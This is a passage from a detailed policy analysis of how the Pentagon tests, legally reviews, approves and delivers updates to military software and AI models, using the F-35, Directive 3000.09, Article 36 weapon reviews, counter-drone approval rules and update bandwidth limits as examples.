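The Pentagon's best-known combat simulator is the Joint Simulation Environment at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. It is for testing the F-35 in battles too dangerous, expensive or secret to stage outdoors, such as the first night of a war against a major power. Pilots sit in cockpits and fight simulated aircraft and air defences.

The F-35's simulator arrived very late. Schmidt and colleagues write that the original team underestimated how much a believable simulation would require, and that the Pentagon abandoned the first design and started again. They regard the second version, which worked, as the standard for others to match. But the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft by the time it was ready. The F-35 completed its initial operational tests in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the following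 March. Engineers could correct the problems that the tests revealed, but the fixes cost more than if the problems had been found earlier, and the jets already in service had carried more risk in the meantime.

The simulator also needs updates. Each major version of the F-35's software requires a matching model of the aircraft, which engineers have to install, compare with real flights and get accredited, meaning that officials formally accept it as accurate enough for a given use. For a version called 30R08, engineers began installing the model in August 2024 and expected accreditation at Patuxent River in early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. This means more than two years of preparation before the first trial whose results count. The F-35 programme planned to fund only two more such models, which DOT&E called unacceptable.

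Having pilots in the cockpits also slows the trials, because a simulated battle must then run in real time. The three-hour calculation above applies only to trials that need no people.

A small drone's image model is easier to keep up to date in a simulator. If the simulator can run the drone's actual software, engineers can swap in the retrained model within minutes. They still have to show that the simulated images are close enough to real ones, since a learned model may react to differences a person would not notice.

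Simulated enemies are also a weakness because they depend on intelligence. DOT&E reported that rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated simulations of them. Recent tests of electronic warfare equipment for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. In fiscal 2025 the office approved 87 test plans. It rejected one test plan and one longer-term master plan, both because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations.

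### DARPA's dogfighting tests

A validated simulation can still mislead if it leaves out the people who will work with the system. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, developed software that easily beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights. It then tested the software in a real aircraft, with an experienced test pilot on board who could switch it off and take control. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the unusual manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation were often what made the pilots switch the software off and end the test.

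The pilots may have recognised a danger that the simulation left out, or they may have stopped a harmless manoeuvre because it looked wrong. A test that ends when the pilot steps in can't show which. Either way, the simulated victories were a poor guide to what the software would achieve with a cautious human on board.

Wallin treats the episode as a problem of user acceptance. His 2025 report for CNAS, *Safe and Effective*, recommends involving operators early in development and testing, instead of waiting for the operational test. If a system changes every week, operators would have to be involved repeatedly, because a pilot who has learned to trust one version may be startled by the next. The operators best qualified to take part may also be unavailable because they are fighting.

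### New computers for the F-35

Software changes on the F-35 got ahead of testing. The Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) upgrade gives the jet new processors, memory and cockpit displays, which later weapons and sensors will need. The upgrade's first software was supposed only to make existing functions run on the new computers, but it was so unstable that the programme put new jets into storage. The services later agreed to accept the jets with a reduced version of the software, which left out some combat functions that older F-35s already had.

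By the end of September 2025, the manufacturer had delivered 158 jets with the new computers. According to DOT&E, none of the jets delivered to the US services was ready for combat, and the first two software versions for them, 40R01 and 40R02, were unfit for operational testing. The testers expect to begin operational testing with the third version, 40R03.

The older jets had trouble as well. These are the last three versions of their software:

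| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test versions planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Test versions needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| First developmental test flight | August 2020 | April 2021 | December 2021 |
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | Not yet released by the end of September 2025 |
| All planned functions included | Yes | No | No |

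The test team stopped operational testing of 30R08 in February 2024, citing critical faults and poor stability. It resumed limited work that October but did not begin full operational tests until September 2025. During fiscal 2025 it reported 17 faults, six of them in the most serious category. Many of the faults affected functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate regression testing.

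The programme had moved most of its developmental test aircraft to the new TR-3 computers, leaving few that could test unfinished software for the older jets. The operational testers, whose job is to judge finished versions, spent much of the year flying unfinished ones to help the developers find faults. They were also short of aircraft. They need about 12 jets to have eight ready for a mission, and funding and contract delays held up the necessary modifications.

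Even the record of faults is incomplete. Pilots sometimes have to restart the F-35's mission systems in flight, but the maintenance software does not log these restarts automatically, and pilots have often failed to report them. The official reliability figures therefore overstate how stable the mission systems' software is.

F-35s could perform all their missions 38 percent of the time in fiscal 2021 and 25 percent in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Air Force officials blamed the 2025 drop partly on late software that left new jets unable to perform their missions, and also on corrosion and scarce parts, according to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). The published figures do not show how much each cause contributed.

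The F-35 is an extreme case, and a drone maker would not expect an update to take 45 months. But regression testing is even harder for a learned model.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of DOT&E. Official counts show that authorised civilian positions initially fell from 126 (of which 106 were filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some reports described a smaller cut, from 94 staff to 45. The number of positions later rose, and those that GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists for January 2026 add up to 45. The order also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that managed the Pentagon's raw test data.

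Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons deliveries. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Members of Congress who oppose the cut wrote to him in August 2026 that, as of May, the Pentagon had still not supplied any analysis to justify it (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

The services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves their plans, observes the tests and reports the results to Congress. The cut to DOT&E's staff therefore left fewer people outside each programme with the authority and knowledge to object to a weak test, but it did not take away aircraft or ranges.

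The clearest effects are on the office's workload. Its list of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, although Breaking Defense reports that some of those removed had merged or been cancelled. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields such as electronic warfare. Senator Warren's office, citing GAO, says they had no access to the institute's central test data for about two months. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

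The cut's effects on the tests themselves are harder to establish. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged 16 of 26 tests (62 percent) fully adequate, a share similar to that of the previous nine years. But the fiscal year ended only four months after the cut, too soon for much of any damage to appear in test results. DOT&E did report that a staff shortage had kept it from observing a cybersecurity test of military office software in August 2025. The F-35 team held only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests that year, but mainly because it had lost its own specialists.

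Robert Behler, who led DOT&E during the first Trump administration, had predicted that about 30 people could not do all the work the law requires, especially the annual report, according to CBS News. The office produced the report in March 2026, but the lawmakers wrote that by the end of July the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's annual reports from the office's website.

Independent oversight is most limited for the programmes the Pentagon is trying to field fastest. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes that use a streamlined route for fielding new equipment, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid operational testing. There is no comparable figure from before the cut, so the cut may not be the cause of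 the low coverage.

### Whether slow testing is itself a risk

Pentagon leaders argue that delay also endangers troops, who have to fight with the old version while testers examine the new one. This argument is especially strong for AI. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects wartime updates within hours or days. He said at the launch of Wallin's report that a model that misses them will go stale and could be "worse than not having AI in the first place".

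Whether a test is worth its delay depends on the numbers. Suppose the old version makes one serious mistake a day and a test of the new one takes ten days. Waiting costs ten mistakes. Suppose also that one update in five has a new fault that causes five mistakes a day, and that users take 20 days to notice it. Skipping the test then costs, on average,

0.2 × 5 × 20 = 20 mistakes

The test is worthwhile if it catches every such fault, but it has no net benefit if it catches only half of them. If users noticed a bad update after five days, skipping the test would lead to only five mistakes, and the Pentagon's argument would be correct. That argument is therefore strongest for errors that are obvious at once, such as a drone veering off course, and weakest for a targeting model whose mistakes may stay hidden for weeks.

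Schmidt and colleagues accept the need for speed but think the Pentagon should keep its experienced testers until automated tools mature. Officials hope these tools will let fewer people do more testing, but Schmidt and colleagues say the ones needed for realistic testing are still close to prototypes. They also cite a 2024 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that found a widening gap between the rate of fielding and the capacity to test. Schmidt and Guertin are not neutral, since both used to head the office, but the GAO audit supports their concern about lost expertise.

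The two sides are closer on how to save time. Schmidt and colleagues suggest letting good evidence from developmental tests count towards the operational verdict. Carroll Quade, who was performing the duties of DOT&E's director, likewise wants to combine tests by contractors, developers and operational testers as far as possible. Wallin worries that treating personnel software like a weapon could slow the Pentagon down. In December 2025 GAO recommended that test policies require involving testers early, testing repeatedly and using more simulation. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

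Testers stopped testing the F-35's 30R08 software because it did not work well enough to test. Approving it sooner would have given pilots the same faults earlier, so the F-35 is also a poor example of testers delaying good software.

### What a combat unit could test

Shanahan doubts that every wartime update can go back to a central test facility. He suggests training people in combat units to test AI and giving them a badge like the one graduates of the Top Gun fighter school have. He offered this as an idea to be worked out. It has some support from the National Academies, which found that forward units often lack the fast data links that commercial systems for updating AI depend on. Such units would probably need their own computers and people who know how to retrain and retest models in poor conditions.

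A qualified tester in a unit could confirm that an update runs on the unit's equipment and works with the software versions that neighbouring units have. The tester could also run the old and new models on recent local recordings and examine the cases where their outputs differ. A unit at the front can also test under real enemy jamming, which the ranges lack.

Small tests are good at catching frequent faults. If an update fails in 20 percent of local cases, 20 independent trials have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one failure. If it fails in 1 percent, the chance is only 18 percent. A unit could therefore reject a badly broken update in an afternoon, but it could not show with so few trials that a dangerous error is rare.

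If 50 units each ran 20 trials, their combined 1,000 trials would be enough to rule out a failure rate above about 0.3 percent, provided the trials were independent and none failed. The units would have to test the same version and send their results to someone who could combine them. If each unit retrained its own model, each of the 50 models would have only 20 trials. Units would therefore get more reliable evidence by testing a common update than by making their own.

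Military units cannot run some tests themselves. They cannot check how the model will behave in next winter's snow or on a front they have not reached, or how an update affects allied systems they never encounter. They also cannot safely attack their own equipment to look for security weaknesses. Testers use permanently grounded F-35s for this because the tests could disrupt a working jet.

A unit tester would also face pressure that a central office does not, because the commander who wants the update that night may also write the tester's performance report. Giving testers a separate chain of command would help, as would a rule that they can reject an update but cannot approve one that has skipped central testing. Under that rule, a unit would still have to wait for the central tests, so local checks would make updates safer but not much faster. To save days, the unit would need authority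 to field a changed system based on its own tests. That would be reasonable for a map display or a small reconnaissance drone that the unit can try out repeatedly, but not for a model that proposes targets, for which 20 local trials are far too few.

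## Legal review and permission to field a changed system

An update that has passed its tests still needs permission before a unit may use it. In the United States, several officials may have to agree, and each judges a different risk:

| Permission | Who gives it | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon review | Military lawyers | Whether the law allows the weapon's intended use |
| Weapons safety review | Safety officials of the service | Whether the weapon could cause accidents |
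| Authority to operate | An official responsible for cybersecurity risk | Whether the software is secure enough to run on a network |
| Spectrum certification | Managers of radio frequencies | Whether its signals would interfere with others |
| Senior review | Three top Pentagon officials | Whether an autonomous weapon is safe enough and leaves people enough control |

These officials examine the whole system when it first enters service. When it changes, someone has to decide whether the old permission still covers it. Depending on the rule, new permission is needed for a substantial difference, a material change or simply a modification, and the rules rarely explain how to measure one. If the threshold is too low, even a corrected map label has to wait for legal review, but if it is too high, a model that no longer recognises ambulances can enter service under its predecessor's approval.

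### Testing after a change under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

After the initial operational tests, every further change must be tested to make sure it has not degraded "critical safety features". Testers should use automated tools where they can, and they must identify any new operating state. The directive defines an operating state as the status of the system, which for a drone might be searching, tracking or attacking. A new or revised state needs its own tests. If the change affects how the system moves from one state to another, the whole system may need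 another operational test. DOT&E, which now has a much smaller staff, directs this extra testing.

The directive's wording suits conventional software better than learned models. If a programmer adds a mode in which a drone circles and waits, the drone plainly has a new state to test. Retraining its image model may leave the drone with the same states and the same permitted moves between them, and change only which pictures cause it to go from tracking to attacking. The directive does not mention machine learning, and a developer could argue that no operating state is new or revised. The safer reading is that retraining revises the attacking state, since the drone may now attack different things.

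The directive also does not define a critical safety feature. But it does require the service that owns the weapon to watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more testing, so that the weapon continues to avoid "unintended engagements". These include any use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. An attack on an ambulance would be an unintended engagement however the software is organised. A move to a new front can require new tests even without an update.

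This clause depends on monitoring that may not take place. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey does not show that anyone has broken the directive.

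Directive 3000.09 also requires that, before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, tests show that its developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive sets no time limit. It also refers only to reprogramming, so a weapon whose developers can retrain the model overnight could meet the requirement even if detecting the error takes two months and approving the fix takes another month.

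### When a changed weapon needs new senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the undersecretary for research for the first and the undersecretary for acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that attack incoming objects, not people, to defend bases, ships or vehicles.

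A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if it differs so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. The difference may be in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Suppose they have approved a drone that finds and attacks tanks in open country:

| Update | New senior approval? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on more images of the same tanks | Probably not |
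| Retraining for use in cities | Probably, because the surroundings differ |
| Adding artillery to its targets | Probably, because the targets differ |
| Replacing the image model with one of another type | Possibly, because the algorithm differs |
| Retraining to recognise a new enemy decoy | Possibly, because the countermeasures differ |

The last row is a problem for wartime updates because a new decoy may be both the reason a unit needs an update urgently and the reason the update needs the slowest approval. For urgent military needs, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. The defense act for fiscal 2026 added a notification requirement for such waivers, according to AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

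An update can also move a weapon out of the exempt group. Suppose an operator selects a particular tank and a drone homes in on it. New software then lets the drone choose another tank if the first has driven away. The drone looks the same and carries the same warhead, but under the directive's definitions it is now an autonomous weapon, because it can attack any tank in the area, which is a type of target rather than one the operator selected.

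A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks. The service that wants the update therefore makes the first judgment, and it has an obvious reason to judge the change minor. Outsiders cannot check how services have used this discretion. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

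The directive applies only to weapon systems, which leaves out much decision-support software. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. There is a good case for this, since one update to such software can affect every weapon a headquarters controls. But a broader definition would bring far more updates into a review process designed for occasional decisions.

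### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security, a law and policy journal, published Tan (2026), *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No new version appears to have been publicly reported by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, but the 2023 text is the latest version whose contents are publicly known.

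The order gives little indication of what an updated system would require. It calls for a directive that respects the chain of command and fits the memorandum's general policy. That policy includes both rigorous testing and removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it does not specify when a changed system needs new tests.

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters most for models that run on a supplier's computers, where the supplier could replace one version with another overnight. But the memorandum does not define a material modification. A company may regard a new version as routine maintenance even though its answers differ on the cases a military user cares about. A contract could avoid disputes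 over what counts as material by requiring notice of every change to the model's weights.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks. He also warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident in an allied country, in the hope that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He did not cite a case in which this has happened.

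### Weapon reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. This obligation applies when they study, develop, acquire or adopt the weapon. The treaty does not prescribe a review procedure or say when a modified weapon becomes a new one. In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross took the view that a weapon modified after its review needs another review.

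The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policies. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Unlike the rule on senior approval, this requirement is not limited to substantial changes, so read literally, it requires lawyers to review every retrained model.

Lawyers would not have to repeat the whole weapon review after each software update. In a review, they assess whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. Retraining a drone's image model does not change the warhead, so the answer about suffering stands. But lawyers would need new test results to reassess whether users can direct the drone at a military target, because that depends on how well the new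 version tells military objects from civilian ones.

Legal reviews would also be too slow for weekly updates. If each review takes ten days, lawyers approve each version three days after the next one is released, so the approved version is never the latest. A system that keeps learning during use has no fixed version to review.

The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, has argued for iterative review, in which lawyers review a system throughout its life instead of only once at the start. They can begin during design by telling developers which test results they will need. After an update, they can reopen only the questions it affects, and they can consider errors seen in combat. Iterative review suits learned models better than a single review because much of the relevant evidence does not exist until people have used the system.

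Iterative legal review faces serious objections. Few lawyers understand both the law of targeting and machine learning, and a force with dozens of frequently retrained models could take up all their time. Lawyers who approve a small change every week may stop examining the changes closely, and a lawyer who has worked beside a development team for two years may find it hard to tell the team to stop. A force may also field a doubtful update because the lawyers will review it again next month. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a weapon is lawful when it develops or adopts the weapon, and a later review does not replace that determination. Iterative review would meet this last objection if each round ended with a written yes or no for one identified version, but the shortage of lawyers would remain.

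Britain is a party to the protocol, and lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out its weapon reviews. Since November 2024 the ministry has also had a policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, that covers an AI system's whole life, not just its purchase. It makes designated senior officers accountable for the responsible use of AI in their part of the ministry. An officer therefore remains answerable for a system after it changes, whether or not anyone has declared the change substantial, but still has to judge which changes matter.

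Some forces have not yet settled their everyday procedures for AI in targeting. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, offers five draft procedures for units because official doctrine does not yet include them.

### Authority to operate

An authority to operate is a formal decision to accept the cybersecurity risk of running software on a military network. Traditionally, developers document the system and its protections, assessors check them, and a designated official grants permission for a fixed period, often three years. A significant change can reopen the process, which may take months.

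In 2022 the Pentagon set out conditions for a continuous authority to operate, which applies to the process that produces updates instead of to each version. The development team has to monitor its security controls constantly, actively defend the system against attack and track where its software components come from. If the responsible official is satisfied, the team can release new versions without asking permission each time, through an approved pipeline of automated tools that build, test and deliver the software.

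A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 relies heavily on such pipelines. It requires them to have their own authorisation and protection, and links operational evaluations to them, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must also treat AI-written code as unverified, and that a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. Teams must record the models and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, which should help investigators trace a faulty update.

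Continuous authorisation can save weeks without lowering the standard of security, because officials don't have to re-examine protections that haven't changed. But it covers only security. A well-protected pipeline can still deliver a model that labels ambulances as troop carriers, unless its automated checks compare the new model with the old one on each class of object.

The same confusion can arise in purchasing. The September instruction tells programmes to use the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of Pentagon purchasing rules for software that developers release in frequent small versions. A 2026 analysis of the pathway warned that changes to a model may pass as ordinary software updates. This could happen even if nobody intends to avoid scrutiny, because the pipeline handles a retrained targeting model and a new map background the same way, as files that replace older files. Programmes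 could reduce the risk with little effort by marking every file that contains model weights and requiring additional tests whenever one changes.

### Faster approval for AI and counter-drone weapons

Pentagon leaders want to shorten all these steps. The January 2026 AI strategy set a goal of making new AI models available to the department within 30 days of public release. It also provided for a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth's instructions that month required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

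Thirty days may be enough for a model that summarises maintenance reports. It is much less reassuring for a generative model that helps to select targets, because the Pentagon's manual for testing AI does not cover such models. The board's power to waive requirements could matter even more than the deadline, because Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, and American weapon reviews also rest mainly on policy. The board appears able to waive a review meant to prevent violations of the law of war, though it cannot waive the law itself.

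Congress could take some of these rules out of the board's control. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would write some of the directive's testing requirements for fully autonomous weapons into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when that article was published. The bill would also authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That could speed up testing, but the organisation responsible for using the weapons would also judge whether they work.

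Hegseth addressed changed systems more directly in a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the Pentagon's announcement, carried by the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information. For tested systems, a single process is meant to cut the wait for an authority to operate from months to days or weeks.

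Officials must also use approvals that other services or agencies have already given. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim or conditional permission while the longer paperwork continues, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

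Much of this is sensible. If the Army has established that a jammer does not endanger its operators, the Navy gains little by spending months on the same question. The legal deadline does not start until the lawyers have what they need, so missing test results should not force them to guess. But ten days is long compared with the rest of a fast correction. In the earlier example of an 18-day correction, approval took 3 days. A ten-day legal review that began only after testing would raise the total to 25 days, though lawyers could avoid most of the increase by starting during the repair.

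The weak point is the condition that a material change must create a new risk. Testing is the main way to find out whether a retrained model creates one, so an official who skips the review because nobody has identified a new risk may miss one that only the review would have found. The word "configuration" could solve this problem if it includes the model's version, since every retrained model would then be a new configuration, but the announcement doesn't say whether it does.

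The memo also makes refusing a request more trouble than approving it. An official who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to the joint task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. In a corrected version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The accounts of the memo mention no similar record for an approval that turns out badly.

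The corrected copy also removed a line about a fielding review coordinated with a deputy general counsel. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The only explanation, in a footnote, is that the new version removes references to the deputy's post, so the change may be administrative. But the task force wants the weapons fielded, and its adviser is now between the reviewers and the general counsel.

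It is reasonable to accept more haste with counter-drone weapons because their targets are machines, the threat to bases is immediate, and operators will usually see whether a drone has come down. The memo does not apply to other weapons. Its material-change rule would be far riskier for a system that proposes human targets and may make mistakes that stay hidden for weeks.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

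Medical regulators have a similar problem with AI that manufacturers retrain after sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is stricter than the counter-drone memo, because a manufacturer must apply even if nobody has shown that the change creates a new risk. A manufacturer that retrains a model frequently could have to file applications constantly.

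In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version, including the results a version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. A version that stays within the plan and passes the tests can go to hospitals without another application. Other significant changes have to go through the ordinary process.

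A military version for a drone that recognises tanks and artillery might look like this:

| | Allowed without new approval | Needs new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | New images of approved vehicle types | Any new type of target |
| Surroundings | Terrain and seasons covered by the original tests | A city, if the tests covered only open country |
| Protected objects | No errors on 299 new, independent images of ambulances | One error or more |
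| Comparison with the originally approved model | Different answers on up to 3% of recordings | Different answers on more than 3% |
| Confidence needed to attack | The same or higher | Lower |

The figures are only illustrations, but rules like these would let officials use measured test results instead of arguing over the word "material". Directive 3000.09 seems to allow such a plan, since a modified weapon needs new senior approval only if it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. Officials could define that scope as a list of permitted changes and the tests each must pass. Lawyers could similarly decide that any version meeting those conditions is lawful for the stated uses. Officials and lawyers would do most of this work before a war, when they have more time to work through disagreements.

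The comparison with medicine has limits because an enemy, unlike a tumour, can adapt to the software. An enemy may respond to a drone by introducing a vehicle or decoy that nobody foresaw when writing the plan, and the resulting update would go back to the slow route. A plan could cover new decoys of known vehicles as a category, but it would have to specify tests that work for decoys nobody has yet seen.

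The FDA is also independent of the manufacturers it regulates, and it receives reports of harm from them and from hospitals. The Pentagon buys, uses and approves its own weapons, often in secret, so the officials who set a plan's limits could loosen them under pressure from a commander or a minister. The plan would need an outside check, such as requiring DOT&E to agree to any change in the limits, and DOT&E would need enough staff to review those changes.

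Advance approval is therefore most suitable for image models that recognise known vehicles and for defensive systems whose failures are easy to see. It should not cover new categories of target or permission to attack in new places, because those changes reopen the questions that lawyers and senior officials answered the first time. Even a good plan should expire after a set number of updates. Testers would then have to repeat all the original tests on the current model, because many permitted changes can add up to a weapon that nobody would have approved in one step.

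## Delivering and installing updates in the field

An approved update still has to reach every system that needs it, and someone has to load it and check that it runs. In the Dhahran case, delivery took twice as long as the engineering. Digital links can now replace tapes, but in combat a link may be slow, jammed or too dangerous to use.

### Sending a model over a poor link

The Pentagon describes such conditions as disconnected, denied, intermittent or limited in bandwidth, a phrase that appears in the Defense Innovation Unit's *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions* (2024). On a link that never fails, the transfer time is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the link. A model of 5 gigabytes contains 40 billion bits:

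| What the developers send | At 64 kbit/s | At 2 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model, 5 GB | 7.2 days | 5.6 hours |
| The same model stored at a quarter of the precision, 1.25 GB | 1.8 days | 1.4 hours |
| Only the changed weights, if they make up 1 percent of the model, 50 MB | 1.7 hours | 3.3 minutes |

These times assume that the update uses the link's full capacity. If a commander reserves three quarters of that capacity for orders and reports, the 7.2-day transfer takes 29 days. Updating small drones is less of a problem. An image model with 12 million four-byte weights takes up 48 megabytes and would need 100 minutes on the slower link.

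Interruptions can matter more than speed. Suppose the 2 Mbit/s link works for an hour at a time before jamming cuts it. A transfer that restarts from the beginning after each break will never finish, because it needs 5.6 uninterrupted hours. If the software splits the file into numbered blocks and requests only the missing ones, the transfer finishes during the sixth hour of contact.

A unit keeping radio silence can receive an update by broadcast, but it cannot ask for missing blocks, because any transmission could reveal its position. The sender therefore has to repeat the file or add extra data that lets the receiver rebuild lost blocks, and both make the transfer longer. Headquarters also gets no confirmation, so it may not know for days which version the unit is running.

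Sending only the changed parts works well for conventional code, where a repair may change only a few lines. Full retraining changes nearly every weight, so the list of changes is about as large as the model. Developers can avoid this by freezing most of the weights and training a small part of the network, but this limits what the repair can fix. The receiving system must also hold exactly the version that the changes were made for, or it will assemble a model that nobody has tested.

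Storing each weight with fewer digits shrinks the file but can change some of the model's answers, so testers have to test the compressed model that the unit will use.

Some systems have no usable link. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Execs Say Navy UV Fleets Need Rapid, Secure Updating* describes a proposal from two executives at Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence consultancy, for updating unmanned vehicles that have lost contact with the cloud. Technicians would download updates to laptops and forward them over tactical radio networks. This could work for a vehicle near its own troops, but someone has to carry the laptop within radio range, and tactical radios are often slow.

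### Time out of action

Loading an update can take a system out of service, as it did with Patriot. Major General Evan Dertien, as commander of the Air Force Test Center, said that maintainers had to take fighters apart to load new flight software. "We don't want daily updates," he told reporters, according to Nextgov's *Keeping up with software cadence at the Air Force Test Center*. If loading and checking an update took one day per aircraft, weekly updates would ground one jet in seven on average.

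Dertien's answer was to make each update small so that it gets through testing quickly. But splitting one large update into five means five installations, which adds maintenance work unless the aircraft's designers have made loading easy. Combining updates may therefore work better for a force whose bottleneck is maintenance rather than testing. Dertien could accept an error in a cockpit display and fix it three weeks later, but he thought flight controls might need much more thorough testing.

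Munitions are a different problem because many spend years in sealed containers. A missile with an external data port can take new software through the container wall. Without a port, technicians have to open the container, connect the missile, load the file, check it and reseal the container. If this takes 15 minutes per drone, updating 10,000 stored drones would take 2,500 hours, or about a month for ten technicians working eight hours a day. If developers released a new version every week, the technicians would never catch up. They could update only the drones that units will use next, but then they would need accurate records of which version is in each box.

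A weapon's processor may be too old for the new model. A larger model may not fit in an old computer's memory, or may take two seconds to identify an object when the weapon has half a second. In *Software-Defined Defence* (2026), Sofia, Mendez and colleagues use the term "lifecycle paradox" for the mismatch between hardware bought to serve for decades and software that must change within days or hours. Developers can shrink the model. Latent AI, one of the companies on a Navy mine-hunting project, reports that fitting models to the drones' hardware made them run four times faster and cut power use by 20 percent. These figures come from the seller, and the gain will differ from one model to another.

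Engineers can also add a computer instead of replacing the old one. The Navy tried this with sonar software by connecting new equipment to a ship's existing hardware. According to Seapower, the program manager said an upgrade done this way took weeks instead of six to nine months in a shipyard. The added computer needs spare space and electrical power, which are available on a destroyer but usually not on a small drone.

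### Aegis updates in the Red Sea

In early 2024, Navy ships already in combat received counter-drone changes to their Aegis software. Navy and company engineers had begun studying recordings from each engagement after the destroyer USS Carney shot down three Houthi missiles on 19 October 2023. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, whose center led the work, told Defense News that the USS Abraham Lincoln's strike group tested the modified software before the Navy sent it to ships in the Middle East. He would not describe the changes but said they had brought "a significant increase in capability".

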